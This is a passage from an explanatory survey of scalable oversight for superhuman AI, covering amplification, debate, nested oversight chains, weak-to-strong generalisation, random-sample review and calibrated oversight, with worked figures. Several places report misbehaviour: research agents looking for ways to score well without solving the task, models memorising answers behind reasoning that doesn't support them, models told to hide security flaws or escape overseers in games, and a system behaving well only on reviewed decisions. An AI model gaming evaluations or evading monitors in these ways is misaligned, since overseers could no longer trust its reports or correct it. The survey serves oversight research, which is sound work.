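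But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose half of each helper's 1% error rate comes from mistakes that every copy makes. The majority vote then brings the chance of a right judgement to only about 60%, and no number of extra copies can raise it above 61%. Using different models as helpers would improve this if they made different mistakes. Voting also doesn't help if the overseer left out an important question or combined the right answers badly.

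Many judgements can be right even if some of their parts are wrong. One bad estimate among 100 may not change the judgement of which transit design is better. Christiano and colleagues require even less, only that several copies together do somewhat better than one. If ten agents together performed 10% better than a single agent, the model would still have something to learn from. That is enough to make a model more capable, but it doesn't show how often the model makes a rare, disastrous mistake.

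Errors can also pass from one round to the next. In the shuffling task, the model with the overseer's help was slightly less accurate at each level than the model alone was one level below, because it needed several correct answers at once. The distilled model was always less accurate than the amplified system it copied. Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors accumulate in recursive reward modelling. They suggest having several agents check one another, or training agents to look for mistakes. If the errors stay within bounds, one could argue by induction, with each well-behaved agent helping to produce another.

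### Whether the trained model keeps the overseer's intentions

A distilled model could also give the right answers while doing something nobody asked for. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this in an exchange with Christiano that MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published. He imagined asking an AI system for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Anyone could test whether the program solved the cube, but that test wouldn't reveal whether it also manipulated the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals.

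A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid the problem, because it would have only that person's properties. Yudkowsky argued that an AI system capable of perfect imitation would have to be extremely powerful, so developers would need to trust a dangerous system before they had the method for making it trustworthy. An imitation just good enough to fool a human examiner could have any flaw that people can't detect.

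Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He wanted a smarter overseer with some insight into the weaker model's reasoning, and methods for finding situations in which that model would behave badly. He thought both were hard problems and said that proof that either was impossible would largely convince him his approach was doomed.

Hubinger describes using such an overseer to check for deception. Each time training moves to a new target, the human and the previous model inspect the new model. Together they are at least as capable as anything the new model has learned to imitate. But the new model may become more capable than its target by finding a more compact way to do the same work, and even a model weaker than its overseers might hide its deception.

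Inspection of this kind also takes time and computing power. In the 2018 experiments, amplification took about twice as much computation per question as ordinary training. Christiano told Yudkowsky that even a tenfold slowdown would make a method almost hopeless, because its users would have to compete with developers who do without it.

### Knowledge that may not divide

Yudkowsky's main objection was that some kinds of understanding are lost when they are divided. In the version of amplification they had discussed, each helper works for at most a day and sees only a small part of the problem. He asked how helpers who start the day knowing arithmetic, and can learn algebra by the end of it, could ever invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that requires a real grasp of calculus.

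They might do it by following rules they didn't understand, as a patient person could carry out a computer program by hand. But none of them could tell whether the method served a good or harmful purpose, so their good intentions wouldn't influence the result. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding the language.

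Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming that well-behaved parts always make a well-behaved whole. In his view, systems go wrong because something in them is searching for the wrong thing. He hoped to start with weak agents that don't do this and combine them without introducing such a search. He accepted that well-meaning helpers could carry out a harmful search together, and that amplification would fail if they did. The two still disagreed about how far thinking can be divided, and Christiano wanted to settle this by testing simple tasks on which they expected different results.

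A related objection is that corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, is difficult to learn in small pieces. For example, a helper asked to shorten a log file may have no way of knowing that an auditor would need the deleted lines. Christiano, who had offered money for criticisms of his approach in *Prize for probable problems*, paid $5,000 for this objection.

Routine decisions, such as whether a refund follows a shop's rules, probably divide well. The objection is stronger for decisions that only a superintelligence could make. Hubinger similarly argues that HCH may not match a very capable system if the work depends on flashes of insight that no group of people can reproduce step by step.

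### What experiments have shown

Christiano and colleagues say that their 2018 experiments shed no light on whether people can divide interesting real tasks. A program that already knew how to divide each problem took the human's place. Besides the shuffling task, the model had to find the shortest route through a network, evaluate a chain of assignments, add up the values that match a pattern and find which group an item belongs to. It learned all five almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers, so the cycle can work when the questions divide cleanly and nobody supplies the final answers.

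Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested what it called factored cognition, in which a group solves a problem although each member sees only a small part of it. The researchers wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews and showed each participant a single step, without the review or the other steps. Participants who saw only the main claim did no better than chance at telling true from false. Having participants judge steps one or two levels below the main claim gave better results, because some of them spotted implausible steps in arguments for false claims. Ought described the analysis as exploratory and acknowledged limits in its method. The result shows that people can catch some bad arguments in this way, but film reviews are much simpler than technical subjects such as Hessian-free optimisation.

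In 2021, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise short passages of a book, then to summarise the summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People could rate each step without having read the book. The final summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books. This process can easily lose a theme that develops slowly over hundreds of pages, since no single passage contains it.

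Programs may be easier to divide, because programmers already write them in parts. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which splitting a program into smaller functions made solving competition-level coding problems more efficient.

Other researchers have tested AI helpers that criticise work, as recursive reward modelling requires. Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that people who read a model's critiques noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries than people who didn't. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues trained a model to criticise code, and reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist, though people working with it did so less often than the model alone.

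If judging a critique is easier than judging the original work, people might be able to oversee very capable systems by judging critiques of critiques. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this with 32 graduates on five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some participants answered the questions, others wrote critiques that compared two answers and gave their own verdict, and others compared two of those critiques. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for answers to 83% for critiques and 91% for critiques of critiques.

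Much of that gain came from having more people work on each question. A critique of critiques uses the work of five people, including the two who answered and the two who wrote the first critiques. It was only 0 to 4 percentage points better, depending on the task, than a majority vote among ordinary critiques that took a similar amount of effort. In a set of 64 questions, one question is worth about 1.6 points.

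They then gave the same people harder questions along with answers and critiques from two AI models, Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Qwen2.5-72B. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Task and model | Model's own answers | People unaided | People judging AI answers | People judging AI critiques | People judging AI critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 46% | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
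| Mathematics, 72B | 63% | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| English, 7B | 52% | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |

People who judged the AI's work did better than they had unaided and better than the AI's own answers. This is encouraging for overseers who are weaker than the system they oversee. But accuracy fell at the last level in all three cases. The falls are small, equivalent to one to three questions out of 64, and could be due to chance. Still, these results don't support the idea that people can keep improving by adding levels. Wen and colleagues also found that AI systems had notable difficulty with higher levels of critique, which matters because amplification would leave most of that work to them.

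The participants saw the whole question and all the earlier work, so the study tests whether evaluation gets easier from one level to the next. It does not test whether a judgement can still be sound when it is split among people who each see only a fragment. Ought's experiment comes closer to testing this, but its evidence is weaker.

### Whether an amplified overseer is still a single overseer

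An amplified overseer counts as a single overseer if one person's way of dividing questions and combining answers governs the whole tree. The standards may still be that person's, but models make most of the judgements that apply them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* notes that as more agents are added, the user does less of the evaluation and relies more on their help. In Hubinger's version of amplification, the model can take the human's place for some of the questions.

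The helpers can supply some of the local knowledge that a central overseer lacks. Christiano and colleagues expect that an overseer who hasn't read a hundred-page document could still divide a question about it until each part depends on one or two facts. If the overseer had to judge an unusual dose, one helper could look up the patient's test results, another the hospital's rules and a third the ward notes. Each would read a small part of the record, and the overseer would read only their answers.

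This works only if the overseer thinks to ask about the fact that matters. In Janssen's example of the confidential documents and the trading desk, helpers that each examined one agent would miss a breach unless the overseer also asked whether anything had passed between the agents. The helpers also need reliable sources. In the 2018 experiments, the most basic questions always received a correct answer immediately, but helpers that rely on a hospital's records can't count on that.

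Christiano and colleagues point out that distillation also requires the training questions to include the smaller questions as well as the ones people care about. A model trained on questions from 50 hospitals can read the rules of a 51st when it starts work there, but it may not have learned which questions to ask if that hospital treats patients the others don't.

A developer could instead let different people oversee different branches of the tree. A pharmacist could train the helpers that judge doses, and a bank's compliance officer could train the ones that judge new clients. Their helpers would know more about each setting. But the experts may disagree about how much evidence justifies breaking a rule, and a model trained on both could learn a compromise that neither chose. Leike and colleagues leave this question out because they consider only one agent with one user.

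## Chains of AI systems that oversee stronger ones

Nested oversight, which some researchers call bootstrapping, passes the overseer's job from one AI system to the next, whereas amplification keeps one person at the top of the tree of questions. People first check a system that is only a little more capable than they are. Once they trust it, that system checks a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. The people who started the chain never have to judge the strongest system's work themselves.

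The number of steps in the chain depends on how far the strongest system is ahead of people, not on how many places it is deployed. The last overseer can be copied, so a chain that worked would help with the volume of decisions as well as their difficulty. But if any earlier overseer trusted the wrong system, every copy of the last one would inherit the mistake.

### The chance of winning one step

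Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such a chain would succeed. They treat each step as a game between an overseer and a more capable opponent that tries to defeat it. Each player has an Elo score, the kind of rating that chess players have, and the scores determine the odds:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))

Here d is the opponent's score minus the overseer's. If the scores are equal, the overseer wins half the time. If the overseer is 400 points behind, its chance of winning is 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or about 9%.

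These scores measure skill at one game. Each model has one score for overseeing and another for evading oversight, and Engels and colleagues relate both to general ability with a line in three parts. The line starts flat because a model below a certain level of ability can't really play, so small improvements make no difference. Above that level, the model's score rises in a straight line. The line eventually flattens when the model plays as well as the game allows, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw however clever they are.

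The researchers first tried this on a game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Language models wrote programs to play it. The researchers measured the models' general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The scores roughly followed the three-part line, though some weaker models deviated from it.

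An overseer with less general ability can still outscore the stronger system in a particular game. For example, a customs officer with a good scanner may catch a much cleverer smuggler. Nested oversight depends on finding games in which the overseer's advantage outweighs the difference in ability.

### The four games

Engels and colleagues then had models play four games that resemble parts of oversight. A chain succeeds only if the overseer wins at every step, so they estimated a chain's chance of success by multiplying the overseer's chances of winning each step. The last column gives that estimate for a chain whose strongest system is 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability.

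| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improved, debaters didn't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As a group of five, identify a hidden opponent | Both sides improved, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a harmful change hidden in a program | Both sides improved, opponents faster | 10.0% |
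| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-play | Overseers improved, opponents hardly did | 9.4% |

Debate did best mainly because a judge who guesses is right half the time, whereas a player who acts at random almost never wins the other games. Its score of 51.7% is only slightly better than chance. More encouragingly, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge, perhaps because each debater faces an opponent who can expose its mistakes. The pattern was similar on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth neither side's score changed much with ability.

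Backdoor Code is more worrying because general ability helped the opponents more than the overseers. However, the more capable models gained their advantage by producing a working harmful change more often, not by hiding it better, so that advantage should level off once nearly every attempt works.

### How many steps to use

Even a chain with good odds at each step can fail often. If there are five steps and the overseer wins each one 90% of the time, then

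chance that the chain succeeds = 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

To win 90% of the time, the overseer needs a lead of about 380 points in the game, even though it is the less capable player. Engels and colleagues compare how well oversight performs with safety standards elsewhere, such as the American goal that a nuclear reactor should suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years. For a five-step chain to fail only once in 10,000 attempts, each step could fail only about once in 50,000, which would require a lead of nearly 1,900 points at each step.

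Adding steps makes each one easier, because the gap in ability is smaller, but it also adds another chance to fail. Suppose the strongest system is 1,000 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability, and each point of general ability is worth one point in the game. Suppose also that the game gives the overseer a 500-point advantage over an opponent of equal ability:

| Steps | Gap in ability at each step | Overseer wins each step | Whole chain succeeds |
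|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 points | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 500 points | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 200 points | 85% | 44% |
| 10 | 100 points | 91% | 39% |

Engels and colleagues make the same calculation for every number of steps from 1 to 20, and five steps give the highest result in this example. A chain can only increase an advantage that the overseer already has. Without the 500-point advantage, a single step would be best, but it would succeed only 0.3% of the time.

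In three of the four games, the best number of steps increased with the gap in ability. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best for a middle range of gaps and one step for larger ones, because the opponents' scores eventually overtook the overseers'. Chains generally succeeded less often as the gap grew, even with the best number of steps.

### What the games leave out

The researchers' 14 models had general ratings between 1,103 and 1,377, a range of only 274 points, so the estimates for a 400-point gap assume that the lines continue straight outside that range. The researchers ran most of the experiments between February and April 2025, and the much more capable models that have appeared since then could have reached a flat part of the line in some games.

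Engels and colleagues measured single steps and multiplied the results instead of running a whole chain. This assumes that a mistake at one step doesn't affect the next. But a flawed system that got past its overseer might approve a successor with the same flaw. The researchers acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors either grow or shrink.

Winning one of these games also may not justify trusting the opponent. A judge who picks the right debater has found the answer to one question, and an overseer who finds a harmful change has learned that one program is unsafe. Neither has shown that the stronger model would make a reliable overseer, which the next step in the chain requires. But losing one game needn't ruin a real chain, because an overseer could run many different tests before trusting a new system.

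The models evaded oversight because the researchers told them to. Engels and colleagues say that models trained to behave this way would be more realistic, but they couldn't retrain many of the ones they used.

A single rating for general ability is another simplification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the abilities of current systems as "jagged" because they do well on difficult tests but fail at some basic tasks. A model could be good at overseeing its successor's legal work but bad at overseeing its code, so the chain might work in a law firm and fail in a software company. Each overseer would therefore have to be tested in each kind of setting.

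### Loss of control through layers

Large firms have a similar problem with layers of managers. The economist Oliver Williamson used this problem to explain why firms don't grow indefinitely in his 1967 article "Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size". A manager can supervise only so many people, so a larger firm needs more layers. In his model, each layer carries out only part of what the layer above intended, and these losses compound from layer to layer.

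Suppose each overseer can supervise ten others, and 90% of the overseer's intentions survive at each layer. Four layers below the top, there are 10,000 agents doing the work, and

share of the top overseer's intentions that reaches them = 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

A fifth layer would allow 100,000 agents but reduce the share of useful work to 59%. Useful work would increase ninefold, while the number of agents, and so roughly the cost, would increase tenfold. At some size, another layer would cost more than the extra work was worth.

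This is fairly encouraging if the overseer's main problem is volume, because ten times as many agents require only one more layer. The person at the top can also skip the layers and inspect a few agents directly.

Nested oversight tolerates losses less well than a firm does. A firm that carries out only two-thirds of what its owner intends can still make useful products, but in Engels and colleagues' model, the whole chain fails if one step fails. The person at the start also can't easily inspect the systems at the far end, because those are the ones people can't judge. Overseeing a superintelligence with millions of deployments might require both a chain to produce a capable enough overseer and layers like a firm's to spread that overseer's work across all the settings.

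### When a student does better than its supervisor

In both models, something may be lost at every step, but an AI trained on a weaker supervisor's judgements can sometimes become more accurate than the supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named and tested this effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023).

They reasoned that a large model already knows a lot about many tasks before anyone trains it to do them. For example, a model that can write complicated code should have some idea whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor's labels (its answers to the training examples) then only have to bring out that knowledge.

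Each experiment used three models. A small model learned the task from correct labels and became the supervisor. A larger model, the student, learned from the supervisor's labels, including its mistakes. The researchers also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels to find out how well it could do, which they called the ceiling. Their measure was:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor's score)

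If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, a fraction of 0.5. A fraction of 0 would mean that the student was no better than its supervisor, and 1 would mean that the bad labels did no harm.

Students did better than their supervisors in almost every case, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median recovery was only about 25%. Rewarding the student during training for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's, raised the median to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% of the gap when the supervisor was nearly as capable as they were, and almost nothing when it was very weak.

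The third task, reward modelling, was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. This is the closest of the three to oversight, and it had the worst results. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

Burns and colleagues also tested a chain in which each model labelled examples for a slightly larger one. Putting two models between the first supervisor and the final student improved results on chess, where a large gap between supervisor and student had been the problem. Early tests showed a small improvement on the language tasks and none on chatbot preferences.

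A real superintelligence could be harder to train in this way. The models in these experiments had been trained on a great deal of human writing, which included examples of people doing such tasks well, but there may be no examples of superhuman work to learn from. A superintelligence would also be good at predicting human judgements, and might learn to reproduce them, including the mistakes. The students in the experiments also weren't trying to deceive anyone, unlike the opponents in Engels and colleagues' games.

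### Later results

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) suggests that a student model can outperform its supervisor because the two have complementary knowledge. A student that would score 60% by itself might reach 75% by learning from a supervisor that scores 70%, if each knows things the other doesn't. If this explanation is right, a chain of very similar models would have less to gain at each step.

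*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues (Anthropic, April 2026), reports the highest figure. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting earlier methods for predicting chatbot preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents then worked on the same problem for five days and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

This doesn't mean the problem is nearly solved. The supervisor and student were both small models, with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and code, but another of their methods failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The agents also looked for ways to score well without solving the problem. In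 mathematics, for instance, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often the right one. Anyone who uses AI systems for oversight research therefore has to oversee that research too.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) studied models that learned by trial and error from few examples or unreliable rewards. How well they did depended largely on what they had learned beforehand. Some models quickly earned high scores by memorising answers, and the reasoning they gave didn't support those answers. An overseer that checked only the answers would have thought these models were learning well.

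### Settings the overseer can't label

If weak-to-strong generalisation were reliable, an overseer wouldn't need to judge every setting correctly. Suppose the overseer judges decisions at an unfamiliar hospital correctly 70% of the time, and a stronger model trained on perfect judgements would be right 95% of the time. If the stronger model were trained on the overseer's judgements instead and recovered 80% of that gap, it would be right 90% of the time. If it recovered only 10%, as was typical for chatbot preferences, it would be right 72.5% of the time.

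The overseer wouldn't know which of these had happened. Measuring the recovered gap requires correct labels, and if the overseer had those for the new hospital, it could train the model on them directly. Without them, it would have to measure the recovered gap in settings it understood and assume that other settings were similar.

There is a little evidence about how far such an assumption holds. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trained a classifier on one set of science questions to predict which questions the stronger model could already answer. The classifier retained some of its accuracy on other subjects and difficulty levels. An overseer could use such a classifier to decide where to rely on the model and where to spend its own effort. But *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a theoretical paper, leaves open whether training on one task preserves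 the quality of a model's judgements on others.

Weak-to-strong generalisation also can't give the student facts it never had, such as a nurse's unrecorded reason for an unusual dose. Because the results are averages, they provide little evidence about rare and very harmful mistakes.

### A race over time

Developers would have to repeat nested oversight as they built stronger systems. Engels and colleagues calculate what would happen if every chain had the same chance of failure, p, and one failure meant a permanent loss of control:

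chance of still having control after k chains = (1 − p)ᵏ

If each chain has a 5% chance of failure, the chance that all of them work falls to about 49% after 14 chains. If developers needed a new chain every six months, they would reach that point in seven years. Needing new chains less often would give people more time, even if the chains were no more reliable.

In practice, the chance of failure would change as both AI systems and oversight improved. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) models this as a race between the capability of AI systems and the capability of oversight, each represented by a single number. AI systems do the research that increases both, so greater capability also speeds up work on oversight.

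How fast each number grows depends on how much extra research labour helps and how quickly further progress gets harder. Li and colleagues represent each factor with an exponent and subtract the second from the first. If the result for capability is above zero, growth keeps accelerating, and capability in the equations reaches infinity on a particular date. A real system couldn't do this, so the equations must stop being accurate before then.

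They first suppose that a fixed share of the AI workforce always works on oversight. If the result of the subtraction is lower for oversight than for capability, the ratio of oversight to capability falls towards zero as the date approaches, whether the share is 1% or 90%. If the result is higher for oversight, the ratio grows without limit. The share determines where the ratio ends up only if the two results are equal.

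Moving a growing share of the workforce away from capability research can prevent runaway growth, but oversight may still fall behind. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, capability grows at a steady exponential rate because more and more of the workforce moves to oversight, where progress gets harder quickly. If both numbers start at 1, their equations give:

| Capability | Share of workforce on oversight | Oversight | Oversight ÷ capability |
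|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1 | 100% |
| 100 | 90% | 13 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 140 | 1.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 1,413 | 0.14% |

By the last row, almost the entire workforce works on oversight, and oversight is over a thousand times as capable as it was at the start, but it has still fallen far behind. Li and colleagues chose the exponents in this example to illustrate the point and did not estimate them from data.

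The example shows a failure of oversight only if adequate oversight depends on the ratio in the last column. Li and colleagues say this is an assumption of the model. The assumption seems reasonable if an overseer has to follow most of a system's reasoning. But in the theory of debate, the number of bits a judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the size of the computation. If the amount of oversight needed grew that slowly, the overseer in the table could easily keep up despite the falling ratio.

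The model also doesn't show that spending a fixed share on oversight is useless, since the share can affect how well oversight works in the meantime and how long people have to intervene. Li and colleagues recommend measuring how much extra labour helps oversight research and how quickly that research gets harder, as well as how much money the research receives.

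## Reviewing a sample of decisions

Debate, amplification and nested oversight are all meant to improve an overseer's judgement of particular decisions. If there are too many decisions to review, the overseer could instead check a random sample and draw conclusions about the rest, as pollsters do with voters.

Suppose an overseer reviews n randomly chosen decisions and finds nothing wrong. If the system's true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the overseer can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher. Statisticians call this the rule of three:

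upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean reviews

After 10,000 clean reviews, the limit is 0.03%. One failure in the sample would raise it to about 0.047%. The formula doesn't include the total number of decisions, so 10,000 reviews give the same limit for a million decisions or a billion. Reading every action by the 30,000 agents in the earlier calculation would take 5,000 people. At the same 30 seconds per action, one person could read a sample of 10,000 in about two working weeks.

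Volume alone therefore doesn't stop a single overseer from estimating the average failure rate. But a system that passes this test could still fail 300,000 times, which is 0.03% of a billion decisions. If only one of the billion decisions is disastrous, the sample has a 1 in 100,000 chance of including it. Nayebi's result on rare states shows the same weakness of random sampling.

The rule also assumes that the reviewer recognises every failure. A reviewer who recognises only half of them can set an upper limit of 0.06% on the failure rate, not 0.03%, and more reviews won't reveal a kind of failure that the reviewer can't recognise. The system mustn't be able to tell which decisions the overseer will review, or it could behave well only for those. The decisions must also keep coming from one fixed distribution, with the same kinds of case in the same proportions. If a hospital opens a children's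 ward, the old sample provides little evidence about decisions for the new patients.

### The cost of variety

An overseer must review 3,000 decisions and find no failures to show that no more than 0.1% of all decisions are failures. To show the same for each of 10,000 settings separately, it must review 3,000 decisions in each, or 30 million in total. At five minutes a review, that increases the work from 250 hours to 2.5 million hours, enough to keep about 1,250 people busy for a year.

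Even then, some of the limits could be wrong. A setting with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of showing no failures in 3,000 reviews, so if all 10,000 settings had that rate, about 500 would pass. To be 95% confident that all 10,000 limits are right, the overseer would need about 12,200 clean reviews in each setting, or 122 million in total.

Reviewing one sample drawn from all the settings would avoid most of this work. Because the same model acts in all of them, a mistake in one is evidence about the others. If the model misreads dates in hospitals, it will probably misread them in banks too. But a pooled sample gives only an average failure rate. If the settings are equally busy, a rate of 0.1% could mean that one decision in 1,000 goes wrong in every setting, or that every decision goes wrong in 10 settings and none in the other 9,990.

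Pooling is reasonable for failures that come from the model itself, but not for those that depend on local rules and facts. The two can be hard to tell apart, because developers adapt a model to each setting with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that any such prompt could make bad behaviour more likely. For example, instructions to act as a health assistant might make a model choose options that give it more power.

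An overseer could compromise by sorting the 10,000 settings into 50 groups and reviewing a sample from each, which would take 150,000 reviews in total. Copies of one shop's assistant clearly belong together, and two hospitals with the same software and rules probably do. But sorting the settings requires knowing them fairly well, and when failures are this rare, it takes many reviews to find out that a group was badly chosen.

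### When only the average matters

In 2021 Paul Christiano argued that an overseer could safely focus on a system's average behaviour if the situation is low-stakes, meaning that no small number of decisions can do serious harm. The overseer can then judge decisions as they arise and keep retraining the system on the results. When the kinds of cases change, the system may do badly for a while, but it adapts before its mistakes add up to a disaster.

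Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out his condition with three quantities:

- ρ is the most that any single decision can matter, measured as the difference in value between the best and worst choices.
- k is the latency, the number of decisions before the system can learn from an earlier one.
- T is the total number of decisions.

Christiano's goal is for the total loss, compared with a system that wants what its overseer wants, to be no more than

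O(ρk√T)

The O means the loss grows at most in proportion to the expression in brackets. Suppose a decision can cost at most $100, the latency is 100 decisions and there are a million decisions. Leaving out the constant factor, the limit is 100 × 100 × 1,000 = $10 million, or $10 per decision. With 100 times as many decisions and the same latency, the total limit rises only tenfold, so the limit per decision falls to $1.

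The product ρk is the damage the system could do before retraining corrects it. The stakes are low only if this damage is small compared with everything that could be lost, and if the system can't interfere with its own training or quickly take control of resources. Christiano offered the low-stakes case as an easier problem to solve first, but warned that even a world full of safeguards might deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people didn't understand. The overseer has time to correct mistakes when the stakes are low, but still has to recognise them.

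### Many deployments at once

Christiano's bound describes a single sequence of decisions. Its extension to many deployments is an inference from his definitions and published theorems, not itself a published result.

If a developer runs m times as many copies of a system and retrains it as often as before, both k and T become m times as large. So does the possible damage before retraining, ρk. Christiano's limit on the total loss then grows by a factor of m × √m. Since there are m times as many decisions, the average loss per decision could rise by a factor of √m.

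Research on online learning, in which a system learns from its decisions as it makes them, suggests that this is too pessimistic. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) measures delay as Christiano does, by counting the decisions a system makes before it gets feedback on an earlier one. Its example is a recommendation service that has to serve new users while waiting to see what earlier ones click. With a constant delay, the best possible guarantee for the total loss grows with √(kT), which is much smaller than k√T.

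A method from 2002 explains the smaller figure. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, describe how k separate learners can take turns, so that each gets feedback on its last decision before it makes another. If one learner's loss grows with the square root of the number of decisions it handles, then

total loss ≤ k × √(T ÷ k) = √(kT)

With 100 learners (k) and a million decisions (T), each learner handles 10,000 decisions and loses about 100 units. Together they lose about 10,000 units, whereas k√T would be 100,000.

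Joulani and colleagues also found that delay does less harm when the cases all come from one fixed distribution. Delay then adds an amount roughly proportional to k to the total loss instead of multiplying the loss. The table applies all three bounds to a system that can lose at most $100 per decision, again without constant factors.

| | Original system | 100 times as many deployments |
|---|---|---|
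| Decisions before retraining | 100 | 10,000 |
| Total decisions | 1 million | 100 million |
| Possible damage before retraining | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Average loss, Christiano's bound | $10 | $100 |
| Average loss, tighter bound for any sequence of cases | $1 | $1 |
| Average loss, one fixed distribution | $0.11 | $0.02 |

Under the tighter bound, adding deployments doesn't raise the average loss, but in the worst case it doesn't lower it either, because the copies learn nothing useful from one another. *Parallel Online Learning* (2011) likewise warns that delay can cancel the whole benefit of learning in parallel. If the cases are all of one kind, the average loss falls, because the copies collect relevant experience faster.

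The possible damage before retraining still rises a hundredfold, so adding copies can turn a low-stakes use into a high-stakes one even if each copy behaves as before. To prevent this, the developer would have to retrain or stop the system 100 times as quickly. In the two hours it took to catch the leak at Meta, the 30,000 agents in the earlier calculation would have taken 1.2 million actions.

These theorems have conditions that real AI systems don't meet. They require a convex loss, which roughly means that a learner who keeps moving downhill can't get stuck in a dip above the lowest point. Neural networks don't have this property, though Christiano expected similar bounds to hold for them. The tighter bounds also compare the system with the best fixed policy, which may be poor. Ryabchenko and colleagues assume that the system's actions can't change which cases come next, which is false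 for an agent that can influence its users or its own future work.

The system doesn't need feedback on every decision to learn this well. *Capacity-Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) studies a learner that can follow only a few pending decisions at a time, as a clinical trial can monitor only so many patients. The learner chooses at random which decisions to follow and gives their results extra weight to make up for those it doesn't follow. The number it has to follow at any moment grows only with the logarithm of T, the total number of decisions. For 100 million decisions, the logarithm is about 18.

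This result requires feedback that shows the system which way to change and how strongly, but a human overseer often gives only a score. When 10,000 decisions are pending and the system can follow only 20, one part of the guarantee for score-only feedback is nearly five times as large as it would be if the system could follow them all.

### Keeping failures to a target rate

An overseer can also try to hold the failure rate at a chosen level. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a method called calibrated collective oversight, in which several weak overseers restrain a stronger agent:

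1. The agent suggests several actions and scores how useful each would be. One of them is a safe fallback, such as doing nothing.
2. Each overseer scores every action.
3. The method gives each action a penalty, which is the total difference between the overseers' scores for that action and their scores for the fallback.
4. It multiplies the penalty by a caution level, λ, subtracts the result from the usefulness score and picks the action with the highest total.
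5. It observes whether the action caused a violation and adjusts λ.

The adjustment is:

new λ = old λ + step size × (loss − target rate)

The loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. With a step size of 0.3 and a target of 10%, a violation raises λ by 0.27 and an acceptable action lowers it by 0.03. Nine acceptable actions therefore cancel one violation, and λ keeps rising as long as more than one action in ten is a violation. If λ rises far enough, the agent always takes the fallback.

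Overman and Bayati prove that

average loss ≤ target rate + (c + 1) ÷ number of decisions

where c is the increase in λ that would make the agent always take the fallback, divided by the step size. If c is 10, the average can exceed the target by at most one percentage point after 1,100 decisions. The guarantee holds for any sequence of cases, even one that an opponent has chosen. If losses become known up to D decisions late, D is added to c + 1, which matters less and less as the decisions accumulate.

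They tested the method on 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, and the researchers told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one about half the time. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each solution but saw only four randomly chosen files from the rest of the program. In a second test, a model played a text adventure that offers rewards for unethical choices. The results with a 10% target were:

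| | Always the fallback | 10% target | No restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software: solutions with a planted flaw | 0% | 9.7% | 55.0% |
| Software: problems solved | 12.0% | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| Game: violation rate | 0% | 10.9% | 21.5% |
| Game: average reward | 35.0 | 49.0 | 54.0 |

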